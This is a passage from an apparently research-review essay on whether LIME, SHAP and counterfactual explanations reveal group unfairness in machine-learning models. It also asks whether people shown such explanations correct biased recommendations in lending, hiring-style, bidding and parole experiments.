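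| Data and sensitive feature | Gap | Gap after retraining without the feature | Reduction | LIME difference | SHAP difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 census, sex | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.013 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, sex | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.044 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, sex | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.127 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| 1994 census, race | 0.099 | 0.102 | −0.003 | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| California, race | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
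| Louisiana, race | 0.261 | 0.155 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

For sex, LIME ranks the three datasets in the same order as the measured gaps, with Louisiana first, the 1994 census second and California third. SHAP reverses the last two. It gives sex a difference of only 0.014 in the 1994 data, where men get high-income predictions 16.5 percentage points more often than women.

Three datasets are too few to show that LIME is the better guide. They can be ordered in only six ways, so a method whose scores were unrelated to the gaps would get the order right one time in six. Both methods rank Louisiana first and disagree only about the other two. LIME's scores for those two are close together (0.132 and 0.116) and come from 100 people of each sex.

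The race results also count against LIME. The gap for sex in California and the gap for race in the 1994 data are almost the same size, 0.108 and 0.099, but LIME's differences are 0.116 and 0.002. An auditor who relied on LIME would see a serious problem in one model and nothing in the other. Across all six rows, the rank correlation with the gaps is 0.54 for LIME and 0.77 for SHAP, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few comparisons, either correlation could be due to chance.

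LIME's differences for sex are close in size to the measured gaps, but probably only by coincidence. Subtracting one group's average LIME attribution from the other's roughly doubles the effect of sex, because LIME by default compares altered copies that keep a person's sex with copies that change it. If a model takes 5 points off for being a woman, LIME gives each woman about −5 and each man about +5, a difference of 10. SHAP measures from the average prediction, so its difference for the same model is 5.

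The methods are better at showing the direction of a gap. In all three datasets, LIME's average attribution for sex was negative for women and positive for men. In a further test on COMPAS data, where the models favoured women and White defendants, the attributions for sex and race matched the direction of the gaps. SHAP's race scores are an exception. The difference in scores between racial groups has opposite signs in the 1994 and Louisiana data, although both models predicted high incomes more often for White people, so it must contradict the gap in at least one of those datasets.

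Papanikou and colleagues also tried counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to a person's details that would reverse the prediction. They used a tool called DiCE to find changes that would turn low-income predictions into high-income ones. DiCE changed the person's sex more often for women than for men, by 43 percentage points in the 1994 data, 10 in California and 16 in Louisiana. Women also needed larger changes overall than men in all three datasets, but the difference was smallest in Louisiana, which had the largest measured gap. Like SHAP's attributions for sex, the counterfactuals therefore matched the direction of the measured gaps but not their size.

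### Retraining without the sensitive feature

Removing sex left 92% of the gap in the 1994 data, 59% in California and 50% in Louisiana. These are reductions of 0.013, 0.044 and 0.127, and SHAP's differences for sex rise in the same order, from 0.014 to 0.076 to 0.194. When race is included, SHAP ranks all six rows in the same order as the reductions, apart from two reductions that tie at 0.013. LIME's ranking doesn't match, mainly because LIME gives sex a large score in the 1994 data, where removing sex barely reduced the gap.

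This makes sense if SHAP measures direct use. If a model subtracts points for being a woman, retraining it without sex removes the part of the gap due to direct use, except for whatever the new model recovers through proxies. The part that was already due to proxies or to real differences in income remains, and the SHAP score for sex never included it.

Papanikou and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves, and a pattern found afterwards in six related rows could be a fluke. The comparison also assumes that a positive difference means the same thing for race as for sex, which their description of the calculation leaves unclear. The sizes don't always match. In the 1994 data, the race difference of −0.092 goes with almost no change in the gap. They also explained only high-income predictions, while the gap depends on everyone.

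Papanikou and colleagues ran SHAP on the retrained models and found that the attributions had shifted to features correlated with sex. In the 1994 data, these were marital status and relationship, a column with entries such as "husband" and "wife". Such entries give a model nearly the same information as the sex column, which would explain why removing that column changed so little. The 2023 datasets have no relationship column, and sex correlates mainly with occupation there.

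The retrained model's chart has no bar for sex and a longer bar for marital status. An auditor who saw only that chart couldn't tell how much the bar had grown, or how much of it reflects marriage itself, since married people may earn more for reasons unrelated to their sex. Comparing the charts from before and after retraining is more informative, because the features whose bars grow may be proxies for sex.

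Removing sex did more for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the gap in correct predictions between men and women fell from 4.0 points to 0.1 in California, from 19.5 to 4.3 in Louisiana and from 9.3 to 6.3 in the 1994 data. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Accuracy fell by one to three points. In California, fairness through unawareness therefore almost eliminated the equal opportunity gap but left more than half of the demographic parity gap, and the attribution of sex was zero in both cases.

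### How averaging can hide the direction

To compare groups, an analyst has to combine many explanations. If $c_i$ is the attribution of sex for person $i$, there are two common ways to average it over the $N$ people in a group:

$$I_{\text{signed}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_i,\qquad I_{\text{abs}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |c_i|.$$

As the college example showed, absolute values can't distinguish a bonus from a penalty. If sex adds 4 points for every man and takes 4 points off for every woman, the absolute average is 4 in both groups. The signed averages are +4 for men and −4 for women, which shows that the model favours men.

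Papanikou and colleagues found that LIME's average absolute attribution for sex in the 1994 data was almost the same for men and women, while the signed average for women was clearly negative. But opposite effects within a group cancel in a signed average, so an auditor needs both figures for each group.

Averaging absolute attributions over everyone can also understate the effect on a small minority. Suppose a model subtracts $d$ from the score of everyone in a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population. Relative to the average, each member gets $-(1-p)d$ and everyone else gets $+pd$, so the absolute average is $2p(1-p)d$. An absolute average of 0.010 therefore means a penalty of 0.02 if the group is half of the population, but about 0.105 if it is 5%, which is about five times as large.

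### A racial gap with almost no attribution for race

That calculation helps interpret a recent result that looks like a clear mismatch. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a tool that checks a dataset for bias inside a programmer's code editor. The tool trains its own neural network on the data, then runs SHAP, LIME and several fairness tests. On the 1994 census data, SHAP gave race an average importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. These scores are in log-odds, a scale on which a change of 0.1 moves a 25% prediction by about 2 percentage points.

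Yet the ratio of high-income prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Even if the disadvantaged group were only 5% of the population, an importance of 0.010 would correspond to a direct penalty of about 2 percentage points for someone with a 25% prediction. That is too small to explain why one group got high-income predictions little more than half as often as the other.

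Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influences the predictions through proxies, but they didn't test this, and differing base rates could also explain the gap. The ratio is also rough because the tool splits the dataset's five racial categories into two groups, according to whether each category's numerical code is above zero. The tool's developers say this method doesn't suit features with more than two values.

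The random forests support the narrower conclusion that models trained on this dataset hardly use race directly. When Papanikou and colleagues removed race from the 1994 data, the gap rose from 0.099 to 0.102, so direct use of race wasn't adding to it. Two teams with different models found a substantial racial gap but little sign that direct use of race causes it. A compliance officer who took the near-zero bar to mean equal treatment would be wrong about both models.

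FairLint-DL also tests for direct use of sensitive features by changing them and recording how the prediction responds. It reports that 96% of the people it examined in the census data face individual discrimination. This need not contradict the tiny score for race, because the test changes age, race, sex and country together, and age has a high SHAP score. The main measure is also doubtful. The formula, as Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari print it, averages a person's predictions across all the changes and calculates how uncertain that average is. Someone whose prediction stayed at 30% throughout would score 0.88 bits, well above the tool's threshold of 0.1, even though the sensitive features had no effect on the prediction.

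### Explanations that fit one group better than another

The mismatches discussed so far arose even when the explanations described the model correctly. Explanations can also misdescribe the model, and do so more often for one group than for another. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reproduces the model's behaviour. Most of the evidence on how fidelity differs between groups dates from 2022 to 2024.

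Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a simple result that connects fidelity to group gaps. The simple model that LIME fits near each person makes its own prediction $E(x)$, which differs from the real model's prediction $f(x)$ by an error $\varepsilon(x)=E(x)-f(x)$. Averaging within groups $a$ and $b$ and subtracting gives

$$\text{gap}_E-\text{gap}_f=\bar\varepsilon_a-\bar\varepsilon_b,$$

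where each gap is the difference in average predictions and $\bar\varepsilon$ is a group's average error. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women. If the simple models are right on average for men but overstate women's approvals by 6 points, the explanations imply a gap of 9 points when the real one is 15.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured these errors on data about income, the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. When they used LIME to explain a neural network on the income data, the share of people for whom LIME reproduced the network's prediction differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On the bar exam data, this share was 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group than overall. With logistic regression, a simpler model that suits LIME's straight-line approximation, the average difference between groups never exceeded 2.4 points.

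These differences are large, but they distort the apparent group gap much less than one might expect. The theorem depends on the groups' average errors, which differed by only 0.8 points between men and women in the income data and by at most 3.8 points in any of the LIME tests. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so LIME could reproduce the group gap fairly well while explaining many individual predictions badly. That would matter more to a refused applicant than to an auditor, who can calculate the gap from the model's predictions anyway.

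SHAP has no such fidelity gap when it uses all the features, because its scores always add up to the prediction. A gap appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to some of the features, as people often do to make a chart readable.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) used tests that can detect flaws in full SHAP explanations too. One test slightly altered every feature outside an explanation's top five. If the explanation has identified the important features, the prediction should barely change. The paper applied this and four other tests to six explanation methods on credit, school and COMPAS data. Of the 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference between groups, while chance alone would produce about eight. SHAP had a significant difference in 30% of its comparisons and LIME in 11%. Eleven of the 30 differences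 were in how many features had sizeable scores, which isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may really use more features for one group.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes by simulating 20,000 people and changing one property of the data at a time. They measured how much LIME's fidelity differed between two groups. The largest differences, all with neural networks, were:

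| Property of the data | Largest difference in LIME's fidelity |
|---|---|
| An input predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |
| The training data omit part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| One group is scarce in the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

The main cause is differential subgroup validity, the problem with the college's entrance test. LIME has trouble with this because, near each person, it fits only one slope per input. If an extra hour of work raises predicted income for men and lowers it for women, one slope for hours can't fit both sexes when LIME's altered copies include both. LIME may therefore be least reliable for some of the models where the role of the sensitive feature is hardest to judge.

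The size of the problem also depends on the set-up. On the same 1994 census data, Mhasawade and colleagues found differences of 4.6 to 7.8 points between men and women, far less than the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues found with a different neural network and different LIME settings. More recently, Papanikou and colleagues tested explanations for 500 people in this dataset by replacing the top-ranked features with their averages. Predictions fell faster than when features were ranked at random, so LIME and SHAP had identified features that matter to the model. But the results were averaged over everyone, so the test could miss poorer explanations for one sex.

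### Hate-speech detection

Better evidence that attributions can detect unfairness comes from text data. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. The sensitive features were words that identify a group, such as "black" or "Muslim". To test for direct use of these words, the researchers replaced them in each comment with the equivalent for another group and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then checked whether the change was larger for comments in which an explanation gave the original word a large attribution.

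The best methods' attributions correlated with the measured gaps between groups. One of these methods was occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in the output. For race, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the measured unfairness in BERT, an older language model, and 0.27 in Qwen3-4B, a newer one. The best methods also worked on models trained to give less weight to the sensitive words.

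SHAP did much worse. KernelSHAP, a version that estimates the scores from a sample of word combinations, had correlations of 0.21 and 0.02. The settings may partly explain this. KernelSHAP probably sampled very few combinations, because it took less than half as long per comment as occlusion, which runs the model about once per word. Wang and colleagues didn't test LIME.

Even a perfect SHAP score would differ from the paper's measure of unfairness, because SHAP estimates the effect of removing a word, while the paper measures the effect of replacing it. If "black" and "white" both raise a comment's predicted toxicity by the same large amount, each has a large attribution, but swapping one for the other doesn't change the prediction.

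The explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared up to seven versions of each language model, most of them trained or instructed in different ways to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution of the sensitive words on one set of comments, then measured unfairness on another set. No explanation method predicted the ranking as reliably as swapping the sensitive words in the first set, which often took less computation. The researchers suggest that bias-reduction methods also change how a model's attributions behave, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

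They also tried to predict gaps between groups in accuracy and in false positive and false negative rates. The attributions did no better than chance, but neither did the same gaps measured on the first set of comments, so this test was too noisy to reveal much about attributions in particular.

Explanations did help in training. When Wang and colleagues penalised models for giving sensitive words large attributions, the gap in false negative rates fell consistently, usually with little loss of accuracy. Other gaps shrank less reliably. They set the strength of the penalty by measuring accuracy and fairness directly, so a developer who tuned it using only the attributions might not get the same benefit.

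The hate-speech and census results are consistent with each other if attributions mainly track a model's direct use of a feature. Within one model, a large attribution for "Muslim" helps to find the comments where that word changes the prediction. On the census data, SHAP's scores for sex and race track the part of the gap that disappears when the feature is removed. An attribution will match the whole gap only when direct use accounts for most of it. None of the three census datasets clearly met that condition. Even in Louisiana, where SHAP gave sex its highest score, removing sex from the model's inputs left half of the gap between men and women.

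## Do people who see these explanations recognise and correct unfairness?

People who see feature explanations often notice when a model uses a sensitive feature directly, but seldom when it relies on a proxy. Experiments have not shown that the explanations help people identify a biased model's wrong recommendations, and the explanations have sometimes made people's final decisions more unequal.

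The lender in the first section approves 60% of men and 45% of women. Suppose a loan officer sees an explanation with each recommendation and can override the recommendation. The explanation could change how fair she thinks the model is, the gap between her approval rates for men and women, or her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Any of these can change without the others.

The model refuses 55 of every 100 women. Suppose 20 of them would have repaid and 35 would not. If the officer distrusts the model and approves 15 of the refused women at random, the approval rate for women rises to 60%, the same as for men, but only five or six of the 15 will repay. An officer who could recognise the model's mistakes would choose all 15 from the 20 who would have repaid. The approval rate is 60% in both cases, so matching the men's rate doesn't show that the officer corrected the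 model's mistakes.

Researchers call the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is how often people follow the advice. The paper reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in various tasks. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

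### The same recommendations with different highlights

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl measured perceived fairness, group gaps and the ability to spot wrong recommendations in a single experiment. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to decide whether 14 short biographies from the Bias in Bios collection described professors or teachers. All participants saw the same recommendations and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

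A third of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw LIME highlights on the words that most influenced the model's prediction. Half of this group saw highlights from a model that could use only 543 task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other half saw highlights from a model that could use only 214 words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so that only the highlights differed.

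Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six errors fitted a stereotype. The models labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Another six fitted the stereotype but were right. The last two, for a woman professor and a man teacher, were right and went against the stereotype. The override rates and gaps below come from the 12 biographies with stereotyped recommendations.

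| | No explanation | Task-relevant highlights | Gendered highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode a wrong "teacher" label for a woman | 58.7% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Overrode a right "teacher" label for a woman | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Overrode a wrong "professor" label for a man | 41.1% | 33.0% | 39.6% |
| Overrode a right "professor" label for a man | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Gender gap in professors misclassified as teachers | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |
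| Gender gap in teachers misclassified as professors | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |
| Accuracy on all 14 biographies | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants who saw explanations did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have scored 57%.

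Yet the gendered highlights halved the gap in error rates between women and men professors, from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7. Participants misclassified fewer women professors as teachers (36.6% instead of 41.3%) but more men professors (26.9% instead of 21.9%), so about half of the improvement came from more mistakes about men. The average of the two error rates stayed at about 32%.

The results for women labelled as teachers show why this happened. With gendered highlights, participants overrode wrong labels 4.7 percentage points more often and correct labels 4.3 points more often. The highlights gave participants a reason to doubt the model when it labelled a woman a teacher, but didn't help them work out whether she was one, so they labelled more women as professors, including women who were teachers.

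Perceived fairness followed the same pattern, with lower ratings accompanying more overrides but not better ones. Among all participants who saw highlights, those who gave the model the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. As ratings fell in the group with gendered highlights, overrides of right and wrong recommendations rose at about the same rate.

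Task-relevant highlights widened the gap among professors to 24.1 points. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that these highlights led people to reinforce the stereotype. Participants did accept more of the "professor" labels for men, including wrong ones, which fits that conclusion well. But they also overrode more of the correct "teacher" labels for women, which fits it less well. They seem to have called more people of both sexes professors. The gap widened because they made fewer mistakes about men professors, while the error rate for women professors stayed at 41%.

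The fairness ratings differed by a full point even though the recommendations were identical. Words such as "faculty" reassured people, although the model made the same stereotyped errors. This is how an ordinary reader might apply fairness through unawareness, the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use the sensitive feature. That idea is unsafe to rely on, because the Bias in Bios models kept their gender gaps even without names or pronouns.

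The participants' suspicion was partly reasonable, because the model with gendered words was less accurate on biographies in general. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.77, against 0.87 for the task-relevant model. But the experiment used only biographies on which the two models agreed, so participants could not benefit from trusting the gendered model less. The experiment therefore shows that highlights don't help people judge individual recommendations, though they might still help people choose between models.

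Two changes in error rates together halved the gap, but neither was significant at the 5% level by itself. Each participant also saw only one kind of highlight, whereas a real model might highlight "she" in one biography and "phd" in the next. And the recommendations were wrong far more often than those of most systems in use, so overriding them indiscriminately reduced accuracy less than it usually would. If the override rate rises by 5 percentage points for right and wrong recommendations alike, accuracy falls by 0.7 points when 8 of 14 recommendations are right, but by 4 points when 90% are right.

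### Gender and women's colleges in loan applications

The gendered words in that experiment were mostly easy to recognise. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when the model relies on a proxy that people may not recognise. They used real loan records from Prosper, a lending website, and assigned each applicant an invented gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. They trained some models with gender as an input and others with the applicant's university instead, which served as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

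The 350 participants, all from the United States, each judged ten applicants, received extra information, and then judged another ten. For each applicant, they saw five ordinary details, such as occupation and loan amount, and either gender or university. They also saw the model's prediction, and some saw a bar chart explaining it. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The women's rate was 67% of the men's, so the model failed the four-fifths rule.

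The bar charts showed the weights of a logistic regression, multiplied by the applicant's value where a feature was numerical. They did not come from LIME or SHAP. For a simple model like this, interventional SHAP would produce similar bars, except that it measures each one relative to the average applicant. The results probably carry over to SHAP charts of simple models, but they don't show how well LIME or SHAP explains a complicated one.

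The next table compares participants who saw charts with those who didn't, over the first ten applicants. "Approval" means the participant expected the applicant to repay on time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Effect of showing the charts | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | −0.89* | +0.11 |
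| Share of people who disagreed with the model because it was unfair | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Approval of women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Approval of men | −4 points | 0 points |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

When the model used gender, the charts made the bias obvious and people rated the model much less fair. They still approved fewer women than people who had seen no chart did. When the model used university, the charts did not make people more aware of the bias, and people who saw them again approved fewer women.

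Participants' comments help to explain the second result. The universities were all similarly ranked liberal arts colleges. Participants who saw no chart relied on their own impressions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon. Among those who saw a chart, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", while others praised the co-educational ones. They treated the negative bar as a sign of the college's quality. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

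Accuracy did rise, by 4 points when the charts showed gender and by 2 points when they showed university. But the researchers calculated accuracy from data in which women, by design, repaid less often, so anyone who approved fewer women would tend to score higher. People may simply have learned a pattern from the charts that predicted repayment in these data. Whether following that pattern was a mistake depends on whether the difference in repayment is real or comes from biased records, as in the earlier discussion of differing base rates. Goyal and colleagues built the difference in to imitate historical bias, so they count the lower approval of women as a loss of fairness.

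The experiment gives clear evidence about perceived fairness and the group gap, but less about whether people can recognise wrong recommendations. The applicants' genders and colleges were invented, so the edited profiles had no true outcomes. The researchers had to estimate the probability that each applicant would repay, and for some applicants it was close to 50%.

### Telling people about the bias and the proxy

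Before the second set of ten applicants, everyone read in a short disclosure that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and that decision-makers should keep to the four-fifths rule. Some of the people whose model used university also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with men or women. The others read only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, for example by using postcode as a proxy for race.

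Most of the rows below compare the same people before and after the disclosure. The last two compare people who had neither charts nor disclosures with people who had both.

| | Gender model, bias disclosed | University model, bias disclosed | University model, bias and college associations disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating, without charts | −0.29 | −0.21 | −0.42* |
| Fairness rating, with charts | −0.01 | −0.43* | −0.66* |
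| Women's approval rate divided by men's, without charts | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's, with charts | +0.09 | +0.10* | +0.16* |
| Fairness rating, both instead of neither | −1.01* | −0.27* | −0.46* |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's, both instead of neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Telling people without charts that the model was biased did not significantly change their ratings or decisions. Telling them which colleges were women's colleges changed their ratings but barely changed the ratio of approvals. They knew that the model was unfair, but not which predictions the unfairness had affected.

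Charts and disclosures worked better together for the university model. A participant who knew that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and saw a long negative bar beside it could tell that the model had marked an applicant down for going there. Approval of women rose by 10 points, approval of men hardly changed, and the ratio rose by 0.16.

However, most of that gain made up for the harm the charts had done. People who saw both charts and disclosures were more aware of the bias than people who saw neither, but their ratio of women's approvals to men's was about the same. The experiment gives a lender that wants equal approval rates no reason to add charts, but a lender that already shows them to its loan officers has a good reason to disclose the proxies as well.

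Even these gains are uncertain. Everyone received some disclosure, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of practice. The disclosure also told people what ratio to aim for, and some may have approved more women because they thought the researchers wanted it. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for the university model when people had both charts and disclosures, though accuracy was measured against the biased standard described above.

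Others went along with the model even when they knew about the bias. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who began with more trust in AI were less likely to notice the bias that came through university. When the model used gender directly, trust made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was, apparently because a bar labelled "gender" is enough to alert even those who trust AI.

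### SHAP explanations and lower bids for Black hosts

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) found the same effect on group gaps with SHAP itself. Participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York, based on real Airbnb listings. A bid succeeded if it was at least as high as the host's secret asking price, and the agent kept a share of the client's savings. The best strategy was therefore to guess the asking price and bid slightly above it.

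Participants could see the host's race, along with 20 other features. Most also saw a model's estimate of the asking price. One version of the model gave noticeably lower estimates for Black hosts, while the researchers had trained the other to treat racial groups almost alike. Half of the participants who saw estimates also saw SHAP explanations, which coloured a feature red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it. In the more biased version, the colours clearly showed that the estimate was lower because the host was Black.

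The clearest test was a pair of listings that were nearly identical except for the host's race. Wang, Liang and Yin measured the gap between each person's two bids as a share of the client's budget. Among people who saw a model without explanations, the median gap was zero. Those who also saw explanations bid a median of 3.6 points less for the Black host, or about $7 on a budget of $200. Across all ten listings, the gap also widened, from 1.1 points without explanations to 2.3 with them. Both effects were statistically significant among the 459 people who passed the attention checks.

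The effect is modest and comes from pooling the two versions of the model. When the researchers compared all the groups pair by pair, they found no significant difference between the biased model with explanations and the same model without them. But there was no sign that the explanations helped people resist the bias, even though the model used race directly and the screen showed this in colour.

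Money may be part of the reason. Black hosts in the data charged about $27 a night less than other hosts, even for comparable listings. Agents who wanted to maximise earnings had an incentive to use that fact, and nobody had asked them to be fair. The study measured bids, not opinions, so some participants may have recognised the bias and followed the model anyway. Goyal and colleagues' participants, who also had to predict an outcome that differed between groups, did so.

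After the first ten listings, participants bid on ten more without the model. The researchers no longer found significant differences between people who had used the biased model, the fairer model or no model at all. If the explanations had taught people to expect lower prices from Black hosts, they didn't keep applying it. But participants had only ten listings to learn from, and they didn't find out whether their bids had succeeded until the end.

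### Does the kind of explanation matter?

Predictions can be explained in ways other than a bar chart or a set of coloured features. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared four types of explanation by asking more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. Two were global, describing how the model worked in general. One of these listed the influence of each feature, and the other described how the model treated different demographic categories. The other two types were local and tried to justify the prediction for one defendant. One reported which changes to the defendant's details would have reversed the prediction, and the other reported how similar defendants had fared.

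The researchers set up two fairness problems for people to find. The first was in the model as a whole. Some participants saw a model trained on the original data. In that model, being African American raised the predicted risk, with a coefficient of 0.177. Other participants saw a model trained on adjusted data, which reduced the coefficient to −0.036. The second problem affected only a few defendants. In 23 cases, the original model would have made a different prediction if the defendant had been of another race. Race had a small weight, so this happened only to people very close to the cutoff.

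According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of the results, local explanations helped people see that the model treated some cases less fairly than others, while global explanations made people more confident that they understood the model and led them to think it was fairer. This makes sense for the 23 defendants, because a reader who is told that a different race would have changed the prediction can see the problem immediately. With only a list of weights, the reader would have to work out how close each defendant was to the cutoff.

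LIME and SHAP charts resemble both kinds. They explain one person's prediction, but by listing each feature's influence, and they don't show whether that influence changed the decision. If SHAP gives gender a score of −3 points, gender changed the decision for a loan applicant who was 2 points short of the cutoff, but not for one who was 20 points short. A sentence stating whether gender changed the decision may be more useful to an applicant than the score, though it would still reveal only direct use of gender.

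Dodge and colleagues also found that people's existing views affected their reactions, both their general trust in such systems and their opinion about using race. Their experiment measured only judgments of fairness. Goyal and colleagues' participants judged the model harshly and then approved fewer women, so we can't assume that a kind of explanation that exposes more problems will produce fairer decisions.

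### Showing the model's bias instead of its features

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. Each participant made decisions alone, with recommendations, and with both recommendations and charts, in varying order. The charts showed how biased the model was between ethnic groups and how much each feature contributed to that bias, rather than explaining a prediction.

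The gaps between groups appeared to shrink at each step. On average, a participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates differed by 27 percentage points when the participant decided alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 with charts as well. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

The number of decisions offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers measured each person's gap as an absolute value, so random differences in either direction count as bias, and these shrink as the number of decisions grows. If someone denies parole to half of the candidates at random, with $n$ candidates from each group, the expected gap is

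$$\binom{2n}{n}\Big/4^n .$$

With 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group, that gives 27, 20 and 14 points. The experiment's averages were 27, 19 and 14, so participants who had no racial bias and didn't respond to the charts could have produced them. Daish and colleagues report that they checked for this problem with a simulation before the study and found no significant effect. Because the results match chance so closely, the experiment is weak evidence that the charts helped.

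One measure of correctness did improve. Of the candidates whom participants denied parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45% to 63%. The rise may be another effect of small numbers. Half of all candidates had reoffended, so if participants made 60% of their decisions correctly, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The average can be as low as 45% only because it weights each participant equally, including those who denied parole to hardly anyone.

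The charts were also unlikely to help people spot wrong recommendations. To control what participants saw, the researchers generated both the charts and the recommendations artificially, so a chart showing high bias was no more likely to accompany a wrong recommendation than a right one. But a real model's bias would affect some candidates more than others, and a useful explanation would have to show which.

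### When do people think a gap is fair?

Even people who see a gap between groups may not consider it unfair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical training, about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one scenario, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible models for both groups. One was 88% accurate for everyone, another was 83% accurate for everyone, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

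Participants preferred a joint model that was equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they knew nothing about the separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, the joint model that kept this difference got the highest average rating. It was rated above the model with 88% accuracy for everyone, which would have helped Race B without harming Race A, although the gap in ratings was mostly too small to be conclusive. Perhaps participants doubted that 88% for everyone was possible, or treated the separate models as the natural starting point.

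Participants' preferences also depended on the presumed cause of the difference. In some scenarios, the race with the less accurate model also had much less training data, which suggests that the developers could have improved the model by collecting more. Participants had no significant preference among the three in these scenarios. In others, a race had more data but still got worse results, which suggests that its cancers were harder to detect. Participants then clearly favoured keeping the difference, in most comparisons.

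This survey measured only opinions, and participants saw no LIME or SHAP scores. It also tested differing base rates only indirectly, with accuracy as a stand-in, because Tong and colleagues thought figures on how common cancer was in each group would confuse people. They collected the answers in late 2023 and early 2024 and kept fewer than a quarter of the people who started, so the results may not represent even technically trained people well.

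But if people judge a gap by what they think caused it, they most need to know the cause, and an attribution chart doesn't show it. In the earlier example, a postcode that only revealed group membership had the same SHAP scores as a steady income that helped people repay. Two people could see the same bar, assume different causes, and disagree about whether it was fair. Similarly, Nyarko and colleagues' participants changed their minds about using race after reading about its likely consequences.

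### Would professionals do better?

Nearly everyone in these experiments was new to the task, and 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used novices. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants agreed with a prediction, reasoning that an AI is usually better than a professional, "let alone an amateur like me". An experienced loan officer might be harder to persuade, because she would have her own idea of which details predict repayment, would have learned over the years which of her borrowers defaulted, and could lose her job for discriminating.

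Experience doesn't always help people recognise a proxy, though. An officer may know a great deal about debt but not know which colleges in her applications are women's colleges. If the proxy is a combination of 20 weak features, even an experienced officer won't be able to spot it from a bar chart. None of the experiments tested that kind of redundant encoding. Attendance at a women's college is an unusually easy proxy to understand once someone points it out, so people would probably do worse with most proxies in real data.

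Each participant judges only a few cases, which limits what the experiments show about individuals. If a participant judges five women, approving one more raises the approval rate for women by 20 percentage points. Only averages over many participants are very informative, and they could hide a minority of people who use explanations well.

It also limits what the participants could see. They judged one applicant at a time, as loan officers often do, and a gap between groups isn't visible in a single application. An officer could agree with every explanation, find each refusal reasonable, and still not know that she had approved far fewer women than men until someone counted her decisions.

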